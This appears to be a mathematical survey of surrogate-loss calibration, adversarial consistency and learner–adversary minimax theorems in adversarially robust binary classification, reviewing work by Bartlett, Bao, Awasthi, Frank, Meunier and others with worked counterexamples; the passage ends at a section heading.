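# Minimax theorems and the calibration of surrogate losses in adversarially robust classification

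## Adversarial risk, surrogate losses and the learner–adversary game

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarially robust classification is the study of classifiers that still give the right class after someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Changes too small for a person to notice can easily fool neural networks, the standard tool for recognizing images and speech. Physical changes can fool them too. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) cites an example from earlier work in which a yellow sticker makes a network misclassify a stop sign.

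A common defence is adversarial training, which alters each training input in the worst allowed way and then fits the network to the altered inputs. The goal is to make few errors under attack, but an error count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based methods can't minimize it directly. The algorithm instead minimizes a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. This substitution raises two separate questions. The first is whether the game between the learner, who picks the classifier, and the adversary, who alters the inputs, still has a stable solution. The second is whether reducing the surrogate loss also reduces errors. Without an adversary, the second question has a complete and mostly reassuring answer, so we begin with that case.

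### Surrogate losses without an adversary

Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The learner picks a function f that gives every input x a real number, its score, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. (A score of exactly 0 needs a convention. Here it counts as −1.) The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average over the data is the classification risk:

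R(f) = ∫ 1[f(x) ≤ 0] dP₁ + ∫ 1[f(x) > 0] dP₀.

P₁ and P₀ describe how the positive and negative examples are distributed over the input space. The total mass of each is the share of its class, so the two masses add up to 1. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

If the learner knew the distribution, minimizing R would be easy. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label +1. Predicting +1 there is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting −1 is wrong with probability η(x), so the best rule predicts the more likely label and errs with probability min(η, 1 − η). The problem is harder with a finite sample and a restricted family of functions. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2003 proof by Ben-David and colleagues that minimizing the error count on a sample is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm always succeeds.

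Hence the surrogate. A margin loss is a function φ applied to y f(x), the score times the true label. This product, the margin, is positive when the label is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The surrogate risk is

R_φ(f) = ∫ φ(f) dP₁ + ∫ φ(−f) dP₀.

The theory usually assumes that φ is continuous, never negative, never increasing, and tends to 0 as the margin grows. To see what such a loss rewards, look at one input where the positive label has probability η, and suppose the learner gives it the score α. The expected loss there is the conditional risk

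C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α),

and C*_φ(η) is its minimum over all scores α (strictly, its infimum, since no finite score may reach it). Five losses come up again and again in this literature:

| Loss | φ(α) | Best score when 1/2 < η < 1 | C*_φ(η) | φ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) | 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) | log 2 |
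| Exponential | e^(−α) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^α) | none finite; the larger the better | min(η, 1 − η) | 1/2 |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | any α ≥ ρ | min(η, 1 − η) | 1 |

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are convex and the other two are not. With two classes, the logistic loss is the cross-entropy that most neural networks minimize. For the hinge loss at η = 0.7, the conditional risk between α = −1 and α = 1 is 0.7(1 − α) + 0.3(1 + α) = 1 − 0.4α, which falls to 0.6 at α = 1. Beyond that, the risk rises again. The best score is therefore 1, which is positive, as it should be when the positive label is more likely.

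The ordinary theory is tractable because this check at one input is enough. The surrogate risk is the average of C_φ(η(x), f(x)) over x, and the integrand at x depends on f only through f(x). If f may be any measurable function, its score at one input does not restrict its score at another. The learner can therefore minimize at each input separately, and the smallest possible surrogate risk is the average of C*_φ(η(x)). *Surrogate Loss Functions*, a chapter of Steinwart and Christmann's 2008 textbook *Support Vector Machines*, proves this for general losses.

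A surrogate loss is calibrated if, at each input, nearly minimizing its conditional risk also nearly minimizes the conditional zero-one loss. This sense of calibration is unrelated to calibrated probability forecasts. A loss is consistent if every sequence of functions whose surrogate risk tends to its minimum also has classification risk tending to its minimum. The definition uses sequences because training produces them and because an exact minimizer may not exist among real-valued functions. For example, with the exponential loss and η = 1, the best score is infinite.

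In ordinary, non-adversarial classification, a surrogate loss is consistent exactly when it is calibrated, so theorists can check calibration to establish the consistency that practitioners want. Suppose the loss is calibrated and the surrogate risk of f₁, f₂, … tends to its minimum. The excess risk is an average of non-negative excesses at single inputs, so along some subsequence the excess goes to zero at almost every x. By calibration, the excess zero-one loss also goes to zero at those x, and because the zero-one loss never exceeds 1, its average excess goes to zero along that subsequence. The same argument applies within every subsequence, so the excess zero-one risk goes to zero along the whole sequence. Conversely, if calibration fails at some η, consistency fails for a distribution that puts all the data at a single input with that η.

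Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, gave the result a quantitative form. They call φ calibrated when, for every η other than 1/2, forcing the score onto the wrong side of zero strictly raises the best achievable conditional risk. The size of that rise is a price for each mistake. Now the excess classification risk of f is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over the inputs where f has the wrong sign, so one can trade mistakes against surrogate excess input by input. Averaging (with Jensen's inequality) yields

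ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ,

where the stars mark the minimal risks and ψ is a convex function computed from φ. For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2). That gives ψ(θ) = θ for the hinge loss and 1 − √(1 − θ²) for the exponential loss. The difference matters in practice. An excess surrogate risk of 0.005 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.005 under the hinge loss, but only about 0.1 under the exponential.

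Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss φ is calibrated, and hence consistent, exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0. The sign of φ′(0) matters because the slope of the conditional risk at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If the positive label is more likely (η > 1/2) and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so a slightly positive score has a lower risk than a score of zero, and by convexity every negative score has a higher one.

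Differentiability at zero matters for calibration. Bartlett and colleagues consider the loss that equals e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. It is strictly convex and decreasing, but it has a kink at zero, with slope −2 on the left and −1 on the right. The conditional risk therefore has slope 1 − 3η just to the left of zero and 2 − 3η just to the right, so its minimum is at α = 0 for every η between 1/3 and 2/3. At an input where 60% of the labels are positive, the surrogate risk is minimized by a score of zero, whose sign carries no information. A sequence of negative scores approaching zero also approaches the minimum surrogate risk, even though every score in it predicts the less likely label.

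Convexity is also not required, since the nonconvex sigmoid loss is calibrated. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that a loss φ meeting the assumptions above is consistent exactly when C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η ≠ 1/2. All five losses in the table satisfy this criterion. It reasonably excludes η = 1/2, where both labels are equally good and neither sign can be a mistake.

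### Adding the adversary

Now let an adversary move each input by at most ε, measured in some fixed norm, before classification. This adversary knows both f and the true label. A positive example at x counts as an error if any point within ε of x has a score of zero or below, and a negative example counts as an error if any such point has a positive score. The adversarial classification risk is

R^ε(f) = ∫ sup 1[f(x + h) ≤ 0] dP₁ + ∫ sup 1[f(x + h) > 0] dP₀,

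where sup, the supremum, is the worst case over all shifts h of length at most ε. Put differently, this risk counts the ordinary mistakes and also every correct answer that lies too close to the decision boundary. A minimizer is an adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial surrogate risk has the same shape with φ in place of the error indicator:

R^ε_φ(f) = ∫ sup φ(f(x + h)) dP₁ + ∫ sup φ(−f(x + h)) dP₀.

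Since φ never increases, the worst case for a positive example is the lowest score in the ball around it, and for a negative example the highest. (Even writing these integrals down takes some care, because the supremum of a well-behaved function over balls can fail to be measurable in the usual sense. Frank and Niles-Weed get round this with a slightly larger class of measurable sets.)

One can still write the risk as an average over x, with weights η(x) and 1 − η(x) on the two suprema. But as Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) stress in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, the integrand at x now depends on the scores in the whole ball around x. Equivalently, the score at x′ enters the loss of every example within ε of x′, so changing it may reduce the loss on some of these examples and increase it on others.

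Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that, for a single input, the best achievable conditional risk is C*_φ(η) with or without an adversary. The learner can give the whole ball around the input the same score, so the adversary cannot increase the loss by moving the input. The adversary raises the optimal risk only when balls around different inputs overlap and the learner cannot give each ball the constant score that is best for it.

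The smallest example of such an overlap has two points on a line. All positive examples are at x = +1 and have mass 0.7, all negative examples are at x = −1 and have mass 0.3, and ε = 1. The adversary can move positive examples anywhere in [0, 2] and negative examples anywhere in [−2, 0], so the two intervals share only the point 0. If f(0) ≤ 0, the adversary moves the positive examples to 0 and the risk is at least 0.7. If f(0) > 0, the adversary moves the negative examples to 0 and the risk is at least 0.3. So no classifier has adversarial classification risk below 0.3. Both f(x) = x + 0.5 and the constant function f = 1 attain this bound, because they are positive on all of [0, 2]. The natural choice f(x) = x classifies the unaltered data perfectly but has adversarial risk 0.7, because f(0) = 0.

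### The game and its value

In the formulas so far, the adversary shifts inputs one at a time, but it is often more useful to let the adversary choose whole distributions. The allowed choices can be described using the ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ from optimal transport. A coupling of two distributions Q and Q′ of equal mass is a plan for moving Q to Q′ that specifies how much mass goes from where to where. W∞(Q, Q′) is the maximum distance any mass moves under the plan that makes this maximum smallest, ignoring moves of zero total mass. More familiar transport distances average over the distances moved, whereas W∞ limits how far every bit of mass moves, as the restriction on the adversary does. The W∞ ball of radius ε around Q contains all the distributions obtainable from Q by moving each bit of mass at most ε.

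Frank and Niles-Weed show that the two descriptions agree: for a Borel function g, integrating the supremum of g over ε-balls gives the same number as maximizing the plain integral of g over the W∞ ball. The learner's problem is thus one side of a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner picks f, the adversary picks P₁′ in the ball around P₁ and P₀′ in the ball around P₀, and the learner pays

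∫ φ(f) dP₁′ + ∫ φ(−f) dP₀′.

If the learner moves first and the adversary responds, the best the learner can achieve is the minimum of R^ε_φ. If the adversary instead commits first to P₁′ and P₀′, the learner faces an ordinary classification task, which it can solve point by point. Its minimum risk is then the average of C*_φ(η′(x)), where η′(x) is the probability of the positive label at x under the altered data. The adversary's problem, the dual, is to maximize this average, which it does by bringing positive and negative mass together so that η′ is close to 1/2. Much of the interest in the game comes from the dual allowing a point-by-point calculation, which the supremum in R^ε_φ prevents.

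Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the dual maximum is at most the minimum of R^ε_φ. The game has a value when the two are equal. A saddle point is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player gains by deviating alone. If a saddle point exists, the game has a value. In the two-point example with the zero-one loss, let the adversary move both classes to 0 and let the learner play f = 1. Against that attack every function has risk at least min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3, and against that function every attack yields exactly 0.3, so this is a saddle point with value 0.3. In general, the existence of a value needs proof. Pydi and Jog proved it for the zero-one loss in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), and Frank and Niles-Weed proved it for surrogates.

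In game theory, a pure strategy is a single definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a random draw among several. A pure strategy for the adversary moves all examples with a given label at x to one point. The W∞ ball also lets the adversary split that mass between points, which amounts to choosing the perturbation at random. The learner in the game above has only pure strategies, each a single function f. A mixed strategy for the learner is a randomized classifier, which draws its scoring function only after the adversary has committed to a perturbation. As long as f may be any measurable function, randomizing does not help the learner under the zero-one loss or under a surrogate that meets the assumptions above. Against a fixed attack, the expected loss of a random draw is at least the loss of the best single function, so randomizing cannot bring the learner's loss below the dual maximum.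 Because the game has a value, single functions already come arbitrarily close to that maximum.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the practice this theory studies, took its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They posed robust learning as choosing network parameters θ to minimize the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is a loss such as cross-entropy and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. They call this a saddle point problem, although in the formula the learner moves first and the adversary second, and it involves no assumption about what happens if they swap.

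Both halves of the problem are hard to solve in theory, since the loss is not concave in the perturbation and not convex in the parameters. For the inner half, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point in the ball around an input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. For the outer half, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs, and then the attack starts again against the updated network. To test the inner search, they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the loss values were very similar, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the search finds roughly the worst case that gradient methods can find, though Mądry and colleagues concede that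 it cannot rule out an isolated worse point. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, their best networks in 2017 were more than 89% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

They also argued that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network, because the loss is then small for every allowed perturbation. This is easy to make exact for margin losses. Whenever an attack succeeds, the margin at the attacked point is zero or negative, so the loss there is at least φ(0). Hence R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f)/φ(0), and the adversarial risk is close to zero whenever the surrogate risk is.

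However, this guarantee is useful only when the surrogate risk is small. In the two-point example every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 0.3, so by the same inequality no surrogate risk can fall below 0.3φ(0). A network with 46% accuracy under attack is also far from zero loss. When classes overlap within the adversary's reach, the learner needs a subtler property, that a classifier close to the lowest attainable surrogate risk is also close to the lowest attainable error, whatever those two minima are. A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers fₙ, R^ε(fₙ) tends to its minimum whenever R^ε_φ(fₙ) tends to its own. This can be required under a particular distribution or under all of them. Calibration also has an adversarial version, which compares the two worst-case losses at a single input and its ball. It is still necessary for consistency, but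 the argument that made it sufficient relied on minimizing point by point and no longer applies.

A saddle point of the surrogate game does not establish consistency either, because it concerns the surrogate risk, measured with φ, while consistency concerns how many errors a learner makes when it plays that game almost, but not exactly, optimally. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, stress that comparing exact minimizers is not enough to prove consistency in the adversarial setting, although it is enough without an adversary. Meunier and colleagues showed that no convex loss, including the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

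## 2020–2021: The first calibration results and their corrections

The study of calibration under attack began with linear classifiers. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) asked which losses remain calibrated when the target is the adversarial zero-one loss instead of the ordinary one. They found that no convex loss does and that some non-convex losses do. Both findings survive in some form, but they used a wrong definition of calibration and wrongly claimed that their calibrated losses were consistent. They later replaced the whole text with a corrigendum, and the results below are the corrected versions.

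### Linear models turn the attack into a shift

Bao and colleagues take inputs x from the Euclidean unit ball and scores f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length exactly 1. An attack that moves x by Δ changes the score by w·Δ. Since Δ has length at most ε, this change is never below −ε, and it equals −ε when Δ points straight against w with full length. The lowest score within reach of a positive example is therefore w·x − ε, and the attack succeeds exactly when w·x ≤ ε. Negative examples behave in the mirror-image way, so the adversarial zero-one loss is

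1[y f(x) ≤ ε],

which is the ordinary zero-one loss shifted to the right by ε. The supremum over the ball has disappeared. The loss depends only on the score at x itself, and the point-by-point analysis becomes available again. This works because all these functions have the same slope. In a richer class, the score at x doesn't reveal how quickly the score changes nearby.

For an input with score α whose label is positive with probability η, the conditional adversarial risk is 1 − η if α > ε and η if α < −ε. If α is between −ε and ε, the risk is 1 because the adversary can cause an error whichever label is correct. So even at η = 1/2, where every score is optimal in ordinary classification, the adversarial risk is 1 for scores inside this band and 1/2 for scores outside it.

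That is enough to rule out every convex loss. At η = 1/2 the conditional surrogate risk is half of φ(α) + φ(−α). For a convex φ this sum is convex and symmetric about zero, so it is lowest at α = 0, in the middle of the band. In two or more dimensions, some unit vector w is perpendicular to x and gives that score. A learner can thus minimize the surrogate at x and still have conditional adversarial risk 1 instead of 1/2. Zero is the only minimizer for the logistic loss, whereas the hinge loss's sum equals its minimum of 2 for every α between −1 and 1.

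A calibrated loss has to make scores inside the band more expensive than scores outside it, even when the labels are evenly split. Bao and colleagues consider losses that are bounded, continuous and never increasing, with φ(−α) > φ(α) for α between ε and 1. They also assume that the conditional risk is quasiconcave in the score for every η, meaning that on any interval it is lowest at one of the two ends. For such a loss, calibration holds exactly when

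φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1.

Checking evenly split labels (η = 1/2) is enough, because the advantage of a larger positive score over the score ε grows as η rises.

The sigmoid loss fails this test because 1/(1 + e^α) and 1/(1 + e^(−α)) add up to 1 for every α. The ramp loss, min(1, max(0, (1 − α)/2)), fails for the same reason. Shifting either curve to the right by β, which replaces φ(α) with φ(α − β), breaks the symmetry. The sum for the shifted sigmoid then falls steadily as α moves away from zero, so any β > 0 makes the loss calibrated, but the ramp loss needs β between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

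The convex losses fail because of inputs whose labels are close to evenly split. Massart's noise condition rules out such inputs by requiring |2η(x) − 1| ≥ ξ for some fixed ξ > 0 at almost every x. The corrigendum adds a proof that, under this condition, the hinge loss shifted by any β ≥ 0 is calibrated however small ξ is. Scores in this class never exceed 1, so the hinge loss never reaches its flat part, and for η > 1/2 its conditional risk keeps decreasing up to the largest available score. The logistic loss requires a larger ξ, because its best score is log(η/(1 − η)), which is guaranteed to lie outside the band only if ξ > tanh(ε/2). For ε = 0.1, the majority label must have probability at least about 52.5% at almost every input. This is a mild requirement at a single input, but it excludes any distribution whose label probability passes smoothly through 1/2.

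### What the corrigendum changed

Calibration compares the conditional risk of a score with the lowest conditional risk achievable at the same input. In a restricted function class, that lowest value depends on the input. For example, a linear function whose weight vector has length 1 can only give an input of length 0.3 a score between −0.3 and 0.3. The 2020 paper took the minimum over functions and inputs together, so it compared each score's conditional risk with the lowest achievable anywhere in the unit ball.

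Take the ramp loss with β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The sum φ(α) + φ(−α) is 1.5 at the edge of the band and 1.25 at α = 1. The old condition compared only these two numbers, so the loss passed. But the sum stays at 1.5 for every α up to 0.5. At an input of length 0.3 with evenly split labels, a score of 0 is then just as good as a score of 0.3, although the adversary can exploit only the score of 0. The corrected condition catches this because it covers every α above ε. The permitted shifts change as follows. (The modified squared loss is the squared hinge loss capped at 1.)

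| Loss | Calibrated shifts, 2020 version | Calibrated shifts, corrected | Corrected, for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 < β < 2 | 1 − ε < β < 1 + ε | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Sigmoid | β > 0 | β > 0 | any positive shift |
| Modified squared | 0 ≤ β < 1 | 0 ≤ β ≤ ε (and some negative shifts when ε is small) | 0 to 0.1 |

The statement of the theorem about convex losses did not change, but some constants in its proof did. The positive theorem needed a second correction. The original assumed quasiconcavity only at η = 1/2 and used an incorrect lemma to derive it for other values of η, so the corrigendum assumes it for every η. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) independently corrected both theorems.

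### The simulations

The best-known figure from this work uses two clusters of points in the plane, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.142 in each coordinate. Bao and colleagues relabelled as negative every positive point with 0 < x₁ + x₂ < 0.25, which added a lot of label noise near the boundary. They then found the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss and under a shifted ramp loss. The hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors, but 10.4% of the points lay within 0.1 of its decision boundary and so were vulnerable to attacks of radius 0.1, compared with 1.2% for the ramp classifier. These percentages are not adversarial error rates, which also include misclassified points farther from the boundary.

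They also tracked gradient descent on 500 training points from this distribution, and from a cleaner one with tighter clusters and no relabelling. On both, the ramp and sigmoid losses brought the excess adversarial error close to zero, and the logistic loss did not. The hinge loss did nearly as well as possible on the clean data but failed on the relabelled data. The clean data violate Massart's condition for every ξ, so the condition, though sufficient for the hinge loss to do well, is evidently not necessary. The surrogate risks in these plots call for some care, because Bao and colleagues computed the lowest attainable value by plugging the adversarially optimal classifier into each surrogate, which assumes that this classifier also minimises the surrogate risk. The trained models also had an intercept, which the class in the theorems lacks.

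The experiments on real data are harder to interpret. They paired the handwritten digit 0 from MNIST with each of the other nine digits, reduced the data to two dimensions, and used ε = 0.1 with all losses shifted by 0.5. Averaged over 50 runs, the ramp loss had the lowest adversarial error of the four losses on five of the nine pairs, and the logistic loss did badly on all nine, with errors between 26% and 32%. But the sigmoid loss, which is calibrated, had a higher error than the hinge loss on seven pairs. A ramp loss shifted by 0.5 is also well outside the corrected range of 0.9 to 1.1, so it is not calibrated, and calibration in the theorem's sense cannot explain why it did well.

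### Why calibration is not enough in a restricted class

The false claim about consistency came from ordinary classification with arbitrary measurable functions, where calibration does imply consistency. This implication holds only if the class contains functions that come arbitrarily close to the best conditional risk at almost every input at once. Steinwart, whose 2007 theory of surrogate losses both groups build on, calls this property P-minimizability. For ordinary margin losses, the class of all measurable functions has this property, but the class of linear functions generally doesn't.

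Minimizing a calibrated surrogate can still produce the worse of two linear classifiers. Suppose all examples are positive, with 60% of them at (0.2, 0) and 40% at (−1, 0), and let ε = 0.1. No linear function is positive at both points. The weight vector (1, 0) is robustly right at the first point and wrong at the second, so its adversarial error is 0.4, the lowest possible. The opposite vector (−1, 0) has an error of 0.6. The sigmoid loss shifted by 0.2 is calibrated, but its risk is 0.607 at (1, 0) and 0.483 at (−1, 0), which is the minimum over all weight vectors. At (−1, 0), the large score on the distant 40% lowers the surrogate risk more than the small negative scores on the nearby 60% raise it.

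The failure in this example comes from the restricted class, in which the same w must be used for every input, and not from the adversary. With ε = 0, the two errors are still 0.4 and 0.6, and the surrogate risk is still lower for the wrong vector.

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, were the first to show that the consistency claim was false. They proved more generally that no continuous margin loss is consistent for linear models under attack when the data distribution is unrestricted. Their counterexample places inputs uniformly on the unit circle. In the version they simulated, every input in the right half is positive and every input in the lower left quarter is negative. In the upper left quarter, the label is negative with probability 3/4. The attack radius is √2/2, or about 0.71.

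With such a strong attack, a classifier whose weight vector points at angle t is robustly positive only within 45° of t, and robustly negative only within 45° of the opposite direction. For every t, the adversary can force an error on the remaining half of the circle. The adversarial error is therefore lowest, at 0.5, when t = 45°, because both robust arcs then lie where the labels have no noise. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error has t = 0°, and its negative arc extends into the noisy quarter, which raises its adversarial error to about 0.53.

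Minimizing the surrogates gives a classifier close to the ordinary solution. At t = 45°, the slope of the surrogate risk in t is proportional to φ(−ε) − φ(ε). This is positive for any loss that is lower at ε than at −ε, so turning back towards 0° lowers the surrogate risk. The surrogate risk still depends on scores in the half of the circle that counts as adversarial error anyway, and reducing it there moves the classifier towards the more likely labels. Awasthi and colleagues computed the minimizers for shifted hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses, estimating every risk from 10 million samples. All four minimizers had t between about 7° and 8° and an adversarial error of about 0.526. The excess of 0.026 over the minimum of 0.5 is small, but more data would not remove it.

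To cover all continuous losses, Awasthi and colleagues vary the width of the noise-free arcs and the attack radius together. A loss that passed this test at every radius would have to satisfy φ(−α) = φ(α) throughout, and so would assign both labels the same value. They also extend the conclusion to supremum-based surrogates, which take the worst case of φ over the ball, because for linear models these are again margin losses, φ(y f(x) − ε). The two-point example illustrates this for the ρ-margin loss. With ρ = 0.5, its worst-case version has risk 0.88 at (1, 0) and 0.6 at (−1, 0), so minimizing it also selects the wrong vector, even though the same loss is consistent when the learner may use any measurable function.

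The circle experiment also contradicted a plot in the 2020 paper, in which the calibrated losses reached the adversarial optimum. Awasthi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to Bao and colleagues having miscalculated that optimum. Bao and colleagues then redid their simulations for the corrigendum. The ramp loss in the circle experiment, which has a shift of 0.2, is calibrated only under the 2020 definition. The sigmoid loss with the same shift is calibrated under both definitions, so it is the clearer example of a calibrated but inconsistent loss.

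### Conditions that restore consistency

Awasthi and colleagues give two conditions under which a calibrated loss is consistent within a class. First, the adversarial error must approach zero along some sequence of functions in the class. Second, some function in the class must attain the lowest surrogate risk over all measurable functions. An average of non-negative quantities can be zero only if almost all of them are zero, so the first condition makes the adversarial loss minimizable at almost every input at once. The second does the same for the surrogate. If the second condition holds only up to a small gap, the guarantee weakens gradually.

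To see whether the surrogate condition is really needed, they built data that satisfy only the condition on adversarial error. Positive examples are uniform on a vertical segment from (0.109, 0) up to the unit circle, and negative examples are uniform on the same segment reflected through the origin. With ε = 0.1, the weight vector (1, 0) has zero adversarial error, but only just, since every example has a margin of 0.109. The six losses gave these results:

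| Loss | Lowest surrogate risk among linear models | Angle of the minimizer (optimum 0°) | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted hinge, ramp, sigmoid, logistic | well above zero (0.35 to 0.81) | 76° to 78° | 7% to 8% |
| Convex loss max(0, ε/2 − α) | 0 | 30° | 1.1% |
| ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 | 0 | 0° | 0 |

The hinge and ramp losses are minimized at the same angle because both are linear over the relevant range of scores. Minimizing either one therefore maximizes the average margin, and the average positive example lies far up the segment. The convex loss in the middle row reaches zero risk, but it is already zero at a margin of ε/2, so classifiers that leave some examples within the adversary's reach can also reach zero risk under it.

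These data have no label noise, so they satisfy Massart's condition with ξ = 1, and the hinge loss is calibrated on them by the corrigendum's theorem. It still yields an adversarial error of 7% to 8%. According to the corrigendum, convex losses are consistent under the two conditions of Awasthi and colleagues, but this result applies to the hinge loss in almost no cases. With unit weights and inputs in the unit ball, no margin exceeds 1, so a hinge loss shifted by β > 0 never falls below β, while unrestricted functions would bring it to zero.

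The experiment also somewhat favors the ρ-margin loss, because ρ is set to the exact distance between the data and the best boundary. A learner who didn't know that distance would have to guess a value between 0.1 and 0.109 to get the same guarantee. The experiment doesn't isolate convexity as the problem either, since the convex loss max(0, 0.109 − α) has zero risk only at (1, 0) and so would do as well as the ρ-margin loss on these data.

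### ReLU functions, neural networks and worst-case surrogates

For nonlinear functions, the adversarial loss is no longer a shifted zero-one loss, so the analysis has to track the lowest and highest scores in the ball around x. Awasthi and colleagues did this for three larger classes. Generalized linear models have the form g(w·x) + b, with g continuous and nondecreasing. ReLU functions are the special case g(z) = max(0, z). One-layer ReLU networks are weighted sums of functions max(0, wⱼ·x), with bounds on the weights. If the intercept b has a large enough range, no convex loss applied at x alone is calibrated for generalized linear models or ReLU functions.

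They also studied the supremum-based convex losses that adversarial training uses. They proved that no worst-case version of a convex, non-increasing loss φ is calibrated for a class that contains the zero function and, for each input, one function that is positive on the whole surrounding ball and another that is negative on it. Let m be the lowest and M the highest score in the ball around x. At η = 1/2, the worst-case surrogate risk is half of φ(m) + φ(−M). Because M ≥ m and φ never increases, this is at least half of φ(m) + φ(−m), which is at least φ(0) by convexity. The zero function attains φ(0), so it minimizes the surrogate, but it errs on both labels under the paper's definition of adversarial loss.

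One-layer networks satisfy these assumptions, so the theorem applies to worst-case logistic loss, the two-class form of standard adversarial training. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why networks are so much less accurate under attack than on clean data. The theorem gives this conjecture limited support, because the failure occurs at inputs with evenly split labels, which are rare in image sets such as CIFAR-10, and the proof doesn't involve how a network is trained. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the worst-case ρ-margin loss is calibrated for one-layer networks with unbounded output weights, and that it is consistent for them under the two conditions of the previous subsection.

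The finer analysis by Awasthi and colleagues strengthens these results by using a weaker definition of calibration. The earlier paper used uniform calibration, in which the surrogate accuracy needed for a given target accuracy must be the same at every input and for every η. The finer analysis lets it depend on both. Fewer losses fail this weaker test, so showing that convex losses fail it is a stronger result. The theorem now requires only that, for some input x₀, the class contains a function that is robustly positive around x₀, one that is robustly negative around x₀, and one that is zero at x₀. Linear functions, one-layer networks and the class of all measurable functions meet this condition. The weaker definition also allows positive results for networks with bounded weights, which are the ones people train in practice.

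### The dispute over a score of exactly zero

The proof for worst-case losses depends on counting the zero function as wrong on both labels. All three papers define the adversarial loss as 1 whenever some point x′ in the ball has y f(x′) ≤ 0, which a score of zero satisfies for both y = +1 and y = −1. Meunier and colleagues objected in 2022 that a classifier has to output one label or the other, and that if a score of zero counts as wrong on both, every convex loss is inconsistent even without an adversary.

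Their example puts all the data at a single input and splits the labels evenly. The surrogate risk of a score α is then (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, which α = 0 minimizes if φ is convex. If zero counts as an error on both labels, this minimizer has a classification risk of 1, while any other score has a risk of 1/2. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses would therefore be inconsistent in ordinary classification, which contradicts the theory that Bartlett and colleagues established. The unshifted sigmoid loss would fail too, since all scores have the same surrogate risk at this input. Of the five standard losses introduced earlier, only the ρ-margin loss would pass this test. If a score of zero instead means the label −1, every score has a classification risk of 1/2 and the problem disappears.

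The corrigendum uses both conventions for a score of zero. Bao and colleagues assign it to the positive label in the ordinary loss but count it as an error for both labels in the adversarial loss. This does not affect their theorem about linear models. A linear function with unit weights and a score of zero at x is positive on one side of x and negative on the other, so the adversary can cause an error for either label under any convention. The choice of convention matters only when the score at x is exactly ε or −ε. The circle counterexample is also unaffected, because such inputs have probability zero there.

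In their full generality, Awasthi and colleagues' theorems about classes containing the zero function are an artefact of the convention for classifying a score of zero. The class of all constant functions contains zero, a positive function and a negative function, so it meets the assumptions, and the theorems imply that the worst-case logistic loss is not calibrated. But perturbing the input doesn't change the value of a constant function. If a score of zero means −1, the problem therefore reduces to ordinary classification with a single score, and the logistic loss is calibrated.

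The conclusion also holds for neural networks, by a different proof. The proof uses the function f(z) = s w·z, where w is perpendicular to x and s > 0 is small. A network with two ReLU units can represent this function. Its scores in the ball around x range from slightly negative to slightly positive, so the adversary can cause an error whichever label is correct, under either convention. As s shrinks, the worst-case surrogate risk at η = 1/2 tends to φ(0), its minimum, while the adversarial risk stays at 1. Because these functions are also measurable, Meunier and colleagues could reject the convention and still prove that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

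The positive calibration results also hold for the loss that assigns zero to one label, provided the class contains a robustly positive and a robustly negative function around the input. Assigning zero this way can only lower the adversarial loss, and under this condition the lowest conditional risk stays at min(η, 1 − η). A surrogate that controls the stricter loss therefore controls this one too.

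## 2021–2022: The minimax theorem, from zero-one loss to surrogate losses

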